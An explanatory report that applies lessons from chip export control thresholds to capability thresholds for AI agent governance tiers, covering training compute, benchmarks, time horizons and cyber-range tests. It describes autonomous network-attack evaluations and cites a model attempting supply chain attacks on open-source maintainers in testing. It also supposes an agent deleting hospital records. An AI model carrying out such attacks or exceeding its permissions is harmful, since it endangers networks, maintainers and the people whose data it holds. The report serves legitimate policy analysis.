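# Capability Thresholds for AI Agent Governance Tiers: Lessons from Export Control Lists

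## Control lists, AI agents and governance tiers

A capability threshold for AI agents determines which agents fall under heavier rules. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions through tools, with limited human oversight. Governments and companies have begun to sort AI systems into governance tiers. A governance tier for agents is a class of agents with its own duties, such as testing, reporting, security or restricted access. Each tier needs a written boundary that specifies which agents it covers.

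A control list is an official list of items whose export needs a licence, with a technical description of each. Governments use these lists to keep some technology from some buyers while letting other trade continue. For decades, export control offices have used them to set limits for technology such as computers, chips, software and drones. Some of those limits became outdated, which is a large part of why their record is useful to anyone now setting capability thresholds for AI agents.

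### The parts of a list entry

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Commerce Control List, the main US list for civilian items with military uses. The list, which is part of BIS's regulation *Part 774*, covers goods, software and technology (roughly, know-how), but not items that another agency controls, such as arms on the separate US Munitions List.

Each entry has a code. Entry 3A090 covers advanced computing chips of the kind AI developers use, and its text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) has all the usual parts. BIS has changed the chip rules several times since then, but the structure is the same.

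The entry begins by describing the item as "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units". A note adds examples, from graphics processors to custom-built chips. Nearly any computing chip fits that description, so the entry needs numerical criteria to narrow its scope.

The quantity that a rule measures is its parameter. The main parameter in 3A090 is Total Processing Performance (TPP), a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The regulation gives it as a formula:

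TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third) that the chip could in theory perform each second, in trillions. The 2 follows the industry convention of counting each step as two operations. The bit length is the size in bits of the numbers being multiplied. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, and so does a chip that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Without the bit length, the second chip would score twice as high as the first, even though its arithmetic is less precise.

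An exporter adds up the figure over all the processing units on the chip and, if the chip works at several bit lengths, takes the highest result. No one has to test the chip, because BIS takes the peak rate to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in its brochures.

A threshold is the value of a parameter at which a rule begins to apply. In the 2023 text, a chip crosses the main threshold if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic silicon, counting only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 therefore crosses the threshold if that area is about 270 square millimetres or less. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) treats density as a stand-in for how advanced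 a chip is, since newer designs pack more operations into less area. Somewhat weaker chips fall into a lower band, where exporters can use a lighter procedure.

One criterion is non-numerical and brings some consideration of intended purpose into an otherwise technical entry. A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres is outside the entry unless its TPP reaches 4,800. CSET explains that officials and lawyers apply this criterion by looking at the chip's hardware features and the maker's press releases and datasheets.

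Exporters must apply for a licence before sending a chip that crosses the threshold to certain destinations, but crossing it does not by itself ban the sale. In 2023 those destinations were countries to which the United States restricts exports for national security or missile technology reasons, or which it keeps under an arms embargo (including China), except for some friendly states. CSET counted 44 countries, plus Macau. Officials judge each application by destination and buyer, so the same chip, with the same TPP, can be approved for one buyer and refused for another. For the H100, then one of Nvidia's strongest AI chips, CSET expected BIS to refuse most licences for China, approve a sale to a French cloud company's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, and refuse a sale to an Alibaba subsidiary there.

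BIS can also set a second threshold on the same parameter to change how officials review licence applications, as it did in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review exports to China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and if the exporter meets a list of conditions. Above those figures, they start from a presumption of denial. One of the conditions is that an independent US laboratory tests samples from each shipment, so published specifications are no longer enough for these sales. The result is in effect a system of three tiers. Depending largely on its TPP, a chip bound for China can need no licence under this entry, a licence that officials may well grant, or a licence that they will almost certainly refuse.

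### Common lists and end-use controls

A licence requirement in one country does little if the buyer can get the same item from another. Partly for this reason, the states in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common control lists for conventional arms and for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. According to Molnár's *General Debate Statement* (2026), the arrangement began in 1996 with 33 states and now has 42, and countries outside it are free to use its lists.

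The members revise the lists every year. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records new wording for items including lasers, imaging sensors and parachutes. It also records the removal of entries for certain temperature sensors and underwater lights, which the members no longer consider militarily significant.

Each government must then write the agreed text into its own rules. In December 2005, the members agreed on a new formula for computer performance, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) added it to US regulations the following April. The process depends on consensus, which has lately been hard to reach. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports that a Russian veto has blocked several additions, and that a growing number of states and the EU have adopted their own controls on the blocked items.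 The United States likewise wrote chip entry 3A090 on its own, outside the common list.

The controls discussed so far are list-based, meaning they apply to an item because of its specifications. An end-use control is a licence requirement that depends on who will use an item or for what, and it can apply even when the item's specifications are below every listed threshold. US regulations put list-based controls in Part 742 and end-use and end-user controls in Part 744. End-use controls can be very broad. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers exporters of microprocessors to a section of Part 744 on military users that starts at 5 billion operations per second. At 32 bits, that is a TPP of about 0.16, or roughly one thirty-thousandth of the 4,800 threshold.

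A Chinese company can use advanced chips without importing them by renting time on them in a data centre abroad. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a newer end-use control to restrict this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule is meant to keep firms from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements" (BIS, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). These chips were already on the control list, but the new licence requirement depends on who the data centre's customers are.

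### What an AI agent consists of

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added an entry for AI models to its export control list. The entry, 4E091, covered the unpublished weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of certain advanced models. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule that created the entry and not enforce it, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* notes. Even if the entry had remained in force, it would have covered only models, and a model is only one part of an agent.

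On its own, a model takes in text or images and produces text. Surrounding software lets it act by giving it a goal, reading its reply for a requested step (such as opening a page or running a command), carrying out that step, feeding back the result, and repeating. The software may also store notes between steps, check the work, or split the job among several copies of the model. It carries out the steps through tools, such as a web browser, a code terminal or a payment service. Permissions determine what those tools can reach. For example, a terminal on a sealed test machine and one on a hospital's live servers are the same tool with different permissions. "Affordances" is the usual term for what a deployed agent is allowed and equipped to do, which covers its tools, permissions, credentials, budget and running time.

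Suppose a company installs the same model twice. The first installation can only read the staff handbook and answer questions about it. The second has an administrator's password, a terminal, a company credit card and permission to run all night. A regulator who looked only at the model would have to put both in the same tier, even though the first can do nothing worse than give a wrong answer about a policy such as parental leave.

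Some small-scale evidence suggests that the set-up changes what an agent achieves. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. At first the agent lost money, sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked. Months later Anthropic tried again with improved models and better oversight tools, including a second agent acting as chief executive, and the business did much better. Since both the models and the software had changed, this comparison can't separate their effects. A cleaner comparison comes from moving the same system to the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Losses on a vending machine measure competence more than danger, but they show that a result from one setting may not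 hold in another.

A chip's TPP is more or less fixed when it leaves the packaging plant, and a customer abroad cannot raise it by changing a setting. The operator of an agent, by contrast, can give it a new tool or password in a minute. Gardhouse and colleagues raise a similar problem with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. They argue that it is based on the tacit assumption that a system has clear boundaries at deployment and a fairly stable risk afterwards, and that agents fit neither part of this assumption well.

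### What a tier does

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes tiers as categories of expected harm, each with a response fixed in advance. Fixing the response early matters because a developer who finds in testing that a new agent can break into corporate networks has a strong commercial incentive to decide that the finding isn't so serious. With a tier in place, the developer or regulator has already committed to a response and only has to determine whether the agent has crossed the threshold.

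Their tiers depend on both the likelihood and the severity of harm. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable, while for a fairly insignificant harm, 85% might be acceptable and 95% unacceptable. An export control list sets a threshold on a parameter that stands in for the danger, without trying to estimate the probability of harm.

The EU AI Act uses a threshold for most of its substantive obligations, which apply only to "high-risk" systems. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under certain EU safety laws, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as the administration of justice or access to education. An agent that a university uses to select applicants is high-risk, while one that books the university's travel is not, even if both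 run on the same model. This threshold depends on use, though the Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models. The high-risk duties start to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### What the parameter has to do

A regulator who wants to sort agents by what they can do needs something to measure, and the measure has to meet four requirements.

A threshold metric should be objective, so that the developer, the regulator and a court would all get the same value from the same facts. Total processing performance (TPP) does well on this criterion because anyone can calculate it from a chip's datasheet.

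It should also be measurable before harm occurs. An exporter knows a chip's TPP before the chip ships. For an agent, the equivalent point is before release, or before an operator gives it passwords, when a regulator has mostly test results to go on. Caputo and colleagues warn that capability tests give only a lower bound, because the system may be able to do more than the testers got it to do.

A capability threshold also has to track danger. The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped its old performance formula for computer exports in 2006, partly because it rated cheap off-the-shelf machines on a par with special-order supercomputers, which mattered far more to national security. The problem is worse for AI agents, because the danger depends on their skill, their affordances, and who is using them against whom.

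Finally, the threshold should be hard to game, so that the only way to get under it is to give up the capability the rule is meant to control. The laboratory tests that BIS now requires for chips bound for China catch exporters who misreport a specification, but they don't stop a manufacturer from designing a chip to stay under the threshold and reporting its specifications honestly.

These requirements conflict. Before 2006, people had suggested several replacements for the old computer formula. The simplest was to count the processors in a machine, while more rigorous ones included memory or the speed of the connections between processors. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, every one of them either raised problems of definition or needed still more confidential data from manufacturers. Agents present a harder version of the same choice. The number of arithmetic operations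 used to train a model is a fairly objective figure, but it doesn't account for the agent's tools. A realistic test of the whole agent comes closer to measuring the danger, but its result depends on who ran the test and how hard they tried.

A parameter that falls short on any of these counts can fail in several ways, all of which have occurred in export control. Threshold decay occurs when a fixed threshold loses its meaning as technology changes. Evasion by design means legally building a product that falls just below a threshold but keeps most of the capability the rule was meant to catch. Misclassification occurs when a threshold catches items of little concern (a false positive) or misses items of real concern (a false negative).

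## Where a threshold can be set

A good parameter still leaves a regulator to decide where on its scale the threshold goes, and sometimes no position works. In 1995, while the US government was reviewing its licence threshold for powerful computers, the Departments of Commerce and Defense commissioned a Stanford University study of this problem. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, argued that such a threshold makes sense only while three premises hold:

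- Some problem of great importance to national security needs a powerful computer, and people without one can't solve it or can solve it only badly.
- Some country of concern has the scientific and military means to pursue that problem.
- The computers have features that allow a government to control them.

A government has no reason to restrict computers that nobody dangerous needs, and even a well-justified restriction may fail if the government can't control them.

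How much computing power a problem needs often depends on a deadline. Goodman and colleagues gave the example of breaking an encryption key within 24 hours. A slower computer finds the same key, but perhaps too late to matter. Pursuing a problem also takes much more than computers. A country that can design an advanced fighter aircraft on a supercomputer gains little if its factories can't build one.

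Some computers are easier to control than others. A manufacturer can keep track of a dozen large machines that its own staff install and service, but not of tens of thousands that dealers sell on. Control also depends on a machine's price, size, age and ease of upgrading. The authors judged the Silicon Graphics Challenge, a workstation with many processors, to be beyond control. Customers had installed several thousand, many bought through dealers, and an owner could start with a small version and add processors later without the maker's help. They assumed that a machine of this kind becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships, once a second-hand market has developed.

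### The usable range

These premises limit the threshold from both sides. Let A be the performance of the best computer that a country of concern can get whatever the rules say, either because it builds its own or because suppliers can't keep track of theirs. Let H be the lowest performance above A that a serious military application needs. A threshold T is usable if

A < T ≤ H

If T is at or below A, exporters need licences for machines that the buyer can get anyway. Goodman and colleagues expected such a rule to burden the industry and damage the credibility of export controls generally. If T is above H, exporters can sell a machine powerful enough for the harmful application without a licence.

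They measured performance in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), the unit of US computer export thresholds until 2006. One group of military applications, including radar imaging and acoustic sensor development, started at about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, including military weather forecasting, started at about 10,000. Comparing their forecast for A with these figures shows how rising availability closes the range where a threshold can be set.

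| Year | A: best uncontrollable computer (MTOPS) | H: next group of applications (MTOPS) | Usable range (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | about 7,000 | 4,200 to 7,000 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | about 7,000 | 4,800 to 7,000 |
| 1997 | 7,600 | about 10,000 | 7,600 to 10,000 |

The range in 1997 is about as wide as the year before, but only because the government has given up controlling the applications at 7,000 MTOPS. The retreat to 10,000 would not last long either, because A was expected to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The computing power that a given application needs also tends to fall as programmers find better methods, which can narrow the range from above.

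A cautious government could set T just above A and control everything it can. It could also set T just below H, which would allow more sales without giving up any further application. In 1995 the choice made little difference, because very few applications needed between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS and manufacturers had sold only a few dozen machines at around 7,000. In either case, the authors wanted the government to recalculate both limits at least every twelve months.

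Goodman, Wolcott and Homer applied the method again in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) and concluded that controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". Military applications were plentiful, but it was getting harder to find one that strongly satisfied all three premises. The 1995 study had already found this problem with nuclear weapons. A simple bomb needs so little computing that export controls can't prevent it, and only the most sophisticated countries were likely to attempt the more demanding design work.

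### The evidence behind the limits

In January 1996 the US government relaxed its export controls on computers, relying heavily on the 1995 study. For countries such as Russia and China, it set the threshold at 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, then examined the basis for the decision and harshly criticized it in *Export Controls* (1998).

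GAO found no empirical evidence for the claim that computers below certain levels were uncontrollable. The study's criteria were vague. For example, tracking could become difficult at 200 machines or at several thousand. The study also called the cost of preventing leaks no longer tolerable without estimating it. GAO also found that countries like China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. Government agencies had no evidence that any country of concern had secretly upgraded an American machine past the threshold, though 17 computers had illegally reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

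The other complaint was about H. The government had asked for an assessment of what countries of concern could do with such computers, but the study covered only American military uses. Its principal author told GAO that the government didn't collect the necessary data. In a companion report, GAO said the executive branch had identified the performance levels that specific countries might need for only one use, nuclear weapons.

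That one exception shows why the missing assessment mattered. According to GAO, a 1998 Department of Energy study found that personal computers were adequate for a new nuclear state's first, rudimentary weapons. But India and Pakistan might now make better use of machines between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, because their nuclear tests that May had given them data. So H differs between buyers, and it can change in a month without any change in the computers.

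The Commerce Department replied that GAO's focus on foreign suppliers was a Cold War idea that made little sense in a global market. A few months earlier, Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration (later the Bureau of Industry and Security) had declared the 1995 predictions correct. But it cited the prediction that machines above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997, a much weaker claim than the Stanford study's forecast of about 7,500. In the longer run, the trend did go the way the study predicted. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reported that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. GAO was still right that nobody had shown in 1996 where A was.

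### Harmful tasks and who could attempt them

For an agent tier, H is the capability that some serious harm requires. Many harms require very little capability. Even a weak model can write a convincing scam email, so a tier for highly capable agents would not address such scams. Breaking into a well-run company's network is a better basis for a threshold, because it takes many dependent steps and weaker agents stall partway in cyber tests.

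Even in this area, thresholds can no longer control some harmful tasks. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that a freely downloadable model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. As with the encryption key, a deadline sets the requirement, since the attacker has to finish before the update arrives. A software maker can therefore raise H by shipping updates faster, without any rule on agents.

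Computers alone never made a country dangerous. The US House Select Committee that investigated technology transfers to China listed what else China needed to get the full value from its computers, including application software, weapons test data and quality-controlled production. An AI agent can supply some of this know-how. Someone who wants to attack a network may need little more than a target, an internet connection and an agent to supply the remaining know-how, and far more people have these than could ever have run a warhead programme. For harms that require a laboratory or a factory, the need for other resources remains at least a partial obstacle. A threshold that makes sense for cyberattacks may therefore be far too low, or too high, for other harms.

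Agents can also cause harm that nobody intended. There was no reason for the Stanford study to cover this, because supercomputers did not start work on warheads unprompted. An agent with broad permissions can misread a routine instruction and delete a hospital's records, in which case the "actor of concern" is a well-meaning IT department.

GAO's complaint about H applies fairly well to agents. Regulators can learn little from capability tests about which attackers would use an agent or what those attackers currently lack. A regulator with only test results would be in the same position as the Stanford researchers, who knew what American laboratories did with their computers but had to guess about everyone else.

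### What a regulator can control

A regulator could try to control access to an agent at three points: the hosted service, the model's weights and the chips it runs on.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it, close accounts, improve safeguards and withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, because users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private systems (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 2026).

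A regulator can still require a developer to guard unpublished weights, though a single theft could undo the control. In an earlier paper, *High-Performance Computing*, Goodman, Levin and colleagues compared how easily different parts of a supercomputer could be controlled. Mass-produced processors were hard to control, partly because tens or hundreds of them fit in a suitcase. Specialised system software was still "reasonably controllable", even though software is easy to copy, because few people had a copy and the hardware was close to useless without it.

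Chips remain physical goods, and licences for the most powerful ones can slow the training of new models and limit how many agents a buyer runs at once. Licences do less to stop someone from running an existing model. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards trailed the best AI systems by a year or less.

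### The open-weight floor

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The best such model is the equivalent of the Silicon Graphics workstation, because it marks what a determined user can get regardless of the rules. It sets the lower limit based on availability, which is A in the Stanford range. The US entry for model weights that BIS abandoned in 2025 similarly exempted models weaker than the best open-weight one.

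*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate of how far this floor lies below the best closed models. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on an index of general capability. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and by this measure it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, in which case the true lag is longer.

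The floor seems to be lower for cyber skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) gives that estimate for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months for two slightly older models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. At Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues described a single case in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). GLM-5.3 had strong capabilities of the same kind about five months after Anthropic announced the first model able to build sophisticated, complete cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic sells closed models and so has an interest in the comparison, but its figure is close to the other two.

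Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) comes closest to measuring agents themselves. It uses data from METR, which estimates the length of the tasks agents can complete, in terms of how long those tasks take humans.

| Estimate | Date | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
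| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | about 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability | about 3 months |

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The range where a threshold can be set opens suddenly when closed models jump ahead, and closes suddenly when an open model catches up. A regulator would need to know the floor for the particular harm, because a floor based on a general index could be too high or too low.

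Mozilla calculates that a 4.4-month lead lets the best closed agent handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. Measured by task length, the gap between the best agent anyone can download and the best closed agent on the market is therefore less than one doubling.

An invented example shows how fast such a space can close. Suppose that a serious network attack requires an agent able to complete tasks that take a human expert 40 hours, and that the best open-weight agent manages 10 hours. If the open-weight figure doubles every four months (Mozilla's estimate is 3.9), then

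months until the range closes = 4 × log₂(40 / 10) = 8

If better attack software also halves the requirement every twelve months, the two figures meet after only six months, at about 28 hours. A threshold that took a regulator a year to adopt would then be useless from its first day for keeping the capability from attackers. The annual review that Goodman and colleagues recommended suited machines that took about two years to become uncontrollable. A floor that trails by three to seven months needs much more frequent checks.

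The floor also depends on how people set up the open model. GAO suggested that officials consider each computer at the highest performance its owner could upgrade it to. By the same logic, the open-weight floor would be what the model achieves with the best tools and extra training that users can add. Published scores will often be too low for this purpose, and AISI says its own set-up probably understates the open models slightly. But regulators are much better able to support their estimate of the floor with evidence than they were in 1995, because anyone can download the best open-weight model and test it.

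### Where agents differ from exported goods

The Stanford argument is stronger for model weights because they can be copied freely. The Russian weapons laboratory received 17 computers, whereas one published set of weights can serve every user with the hardware to run it. Goodman and colleagues thought that controls could still be worthwhile if they forced an adversary to pay more and wait longer, but getting around the rule may not cost extra. On tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI put the cost at $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for the closed model it most resembled, at list prices. A user who turns to the open model has to wait a few months and then saves money. AISI notes that the wait still has some value because defenders with access to the closed models can use it to prepare.

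Hosted access weakens the argument, because it allows control that computer exporters never had. American officials who inspected an exported computer could confirm that it was in the right place but not what it was doing, while the developer of a hosted agent can see what the agent is doing. Satellites are a precedent. Lewis, in *H200*, an essay very critical of export controls, says that the United States preferred selling satellite images as a service to selling the satellites, since this gave it more control over access. But he also says that foreign companies went on to build small satellites that took adequate pictures. Control through a service works only for capabilities that customers can't get elsewhere, so the floor still applies.

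Where a threshold can be set depends most on the purpose of the tier. Unlike a licence refusal, a duty to test an agent, keep logs or limit its permissions can prevent harm even when the same capability is freely available, because most operators are identifiable organisations that aren't trying to evade the law. The hospital whose agent might delete its records can take these precautions with an open-weight model as easily as with a closed one. Goodman and colleagues similarly allowed in 1995 that a threshold barely above the floor might be useful if it served mainly to make officials look more closely at individual sales.

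A tier meant to keep a capability from hostile users therefore has to set its threshold above the open-weight floor, and that threshold will probably not last long. A tier meant to make ordinary operators careful can start well below the floor, but its duties would have to apply to whoever deploys the agent. If they applied only to hosted services, operators would have a reason to switch to a downloaded model that no one monitors.

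## Capability parameters for AI agents

A regulator who wants an equivalent of Total Processing Performance for AI agents has six main candidates. In the effort they take to measure, they range from a number that a developer can calculate before the model exists to the result of an experiment with hundreds of people.

| Parameter | Who can obtain it | Earliest point | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
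| Training compute (operations used to train the model) | The developer | Before training starts | Almost nothing |
| Benchmark score (share of a fixed set of tasks solved) | Anyone with access to the model | As soon as the model runs | Hours or days of computing |
| Time horizon (length of task the agent can complete) | A tester with many timed tasks | As soon as the model runs | Timing human experts, then one to two weeks per model |
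| Completion of a realistic task from start to finish | A specialist tester | Before release, if the developer gives access | Months of work to build the test |
| Help to a human attacker | A research group with volunteers | Before release, if the developer waits | Hundreds of participants |
| Affordances (tools, permissions, budget and so on) | The operator | At deployment | An inventory, repeated after every change |

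### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a typical language model, developers estimate it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model reads a token and about four more when the training program calculates a correction. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

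Training compute is about as objective a measure as a chip's total processing performance (TPP), and the EU AI Act uses it for general-purpose models, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It is harder for outsiders to check, though, because regulators depend on the developer's records for closed models.

The bigger problem is that training compute measures an input to capability, not capability itself. Developers get more capability from the same amount of compute each year, and the measure leaves out everything that happens after training, including the choice of tools and permissions.

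### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually with automatic marking. It measures performance directly, but benchmarks wear out.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, was for a long time the standard benchmark for coding agents. The agent gets the code and a description of the problem, edits the code, and succeeds if the edited code passes the project's tests. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped to select the problems, said that the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training and could solve them from memory. OpenAI also audited the tests and found many of them rejected correct solutions.

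Memorization raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so a difference of a few points near the top no longer indicates which agent is better. If a regulator had put every agent above 75% in a higher tier, the rule would still apply, but nobody could say what the threshold measured. Developers who tune their systems to a test make this problem worse.

A benchmark can also become too easy to distinguish between the most capable models. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a complete working attack. In July 2026, the British and American testing institutes used it to compare the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 with other models (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released later that year, scored 100% (Gooding, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source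 Maintainers in Testing*), so even a more dangerous model couldn't score higher.

Testers respond by adding harder problems, but they don't always know which problems are harder for an agent. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of attacks on real software and hardware in four grades of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. The older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17% of the first three grades. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so a tier that started at "solves most Medium challenges" would depend on a label that doesn't match how difficult the challenges are for agents.

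### Task time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed measuring agents by their time horizon, a scale with no upper limit of 100%. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours. The agent may need only minutes, because the time horizon measures the difficulty of the task.

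METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR obtains these figures. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Finally it fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. With the logarithm of task length as the input, the curve has the form

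P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A hypothetical agent makes ten attempts at tasks of each of three lengths. It succeeds eight times at one hour, five times at four hours and twice at sixteen hours. These success rates fit the curve 1 / (1 + t/4) exactly, where t is the task length in hours. The agent's 50% horizon is therefore four hours, and its 80% horizon is one hour. A tier that began at "a time horizon of two hours" would include this agent if the rule used the 50% horizon but exclude it if the rule used the 80% horizon.

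METR added GPT-5 to its measurements in August 2025 and put the model's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Success varied widely even among tasks near that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 99% horizon would matter more to a hospital than a 50% horizon, but METR doesn't report one because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

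By May 2026, METR had added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the scale, warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If an agent succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the data don't include the point where its success rate falls to half, so the estimated horizon depends on how far the tester extends the curve. Writing longer tasks is expensive because a human expert has to spend several days on each one to time it. The measure is therefore least reliable for the most capable agents, which a top tier is meant to identify.

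An agent's time horizon also differs by field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas including self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, and found similar growth but different absolute horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A two-hour threshold for software therefore has no particular meaning for fraud or chemistry. Agents also do worse on messier tasks than on METR's self-contained ones.

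Capability estimates change even within one field. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut that to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. It couldn't re-estimate some of the others because they were no longer publicly available. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its statistical fitting that had affected published values. Researchers can adjust to such corrections, but one could move an agent close to a legal threshold into a different tier.

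### Completing a realistic attack

AISI tests agents' cyber skills on simulated networks called cyber ranges. The agent must plan an attack, link many steps together and recover when one fails. Simpler security exercises, in which the agent looks for a hidden piece of text on a vulnerable machine, leave much of this out. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* criticises these exercises for limited complexity and for representing defenders' monitoring poorly.

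AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the result from its hardest range so far. Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the security firm SpecterOps helped and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had a weak route planted for the agent to find, but Zero Energy had none, so the models had to discover one that its builders didn't know about.

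| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

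Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would achieve this less than 5% of the time. But the result holds only for the test conditions, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Automated security controls were running, but no security team watched the network or responded. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, roughly what an attacker would have with a foothold but no passwords.

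Most of these conditions made the attack easier, but the models had no internet access. AISI treats the result as a lower bound on what the models can do. It plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, which should show how much the mistake mattered.

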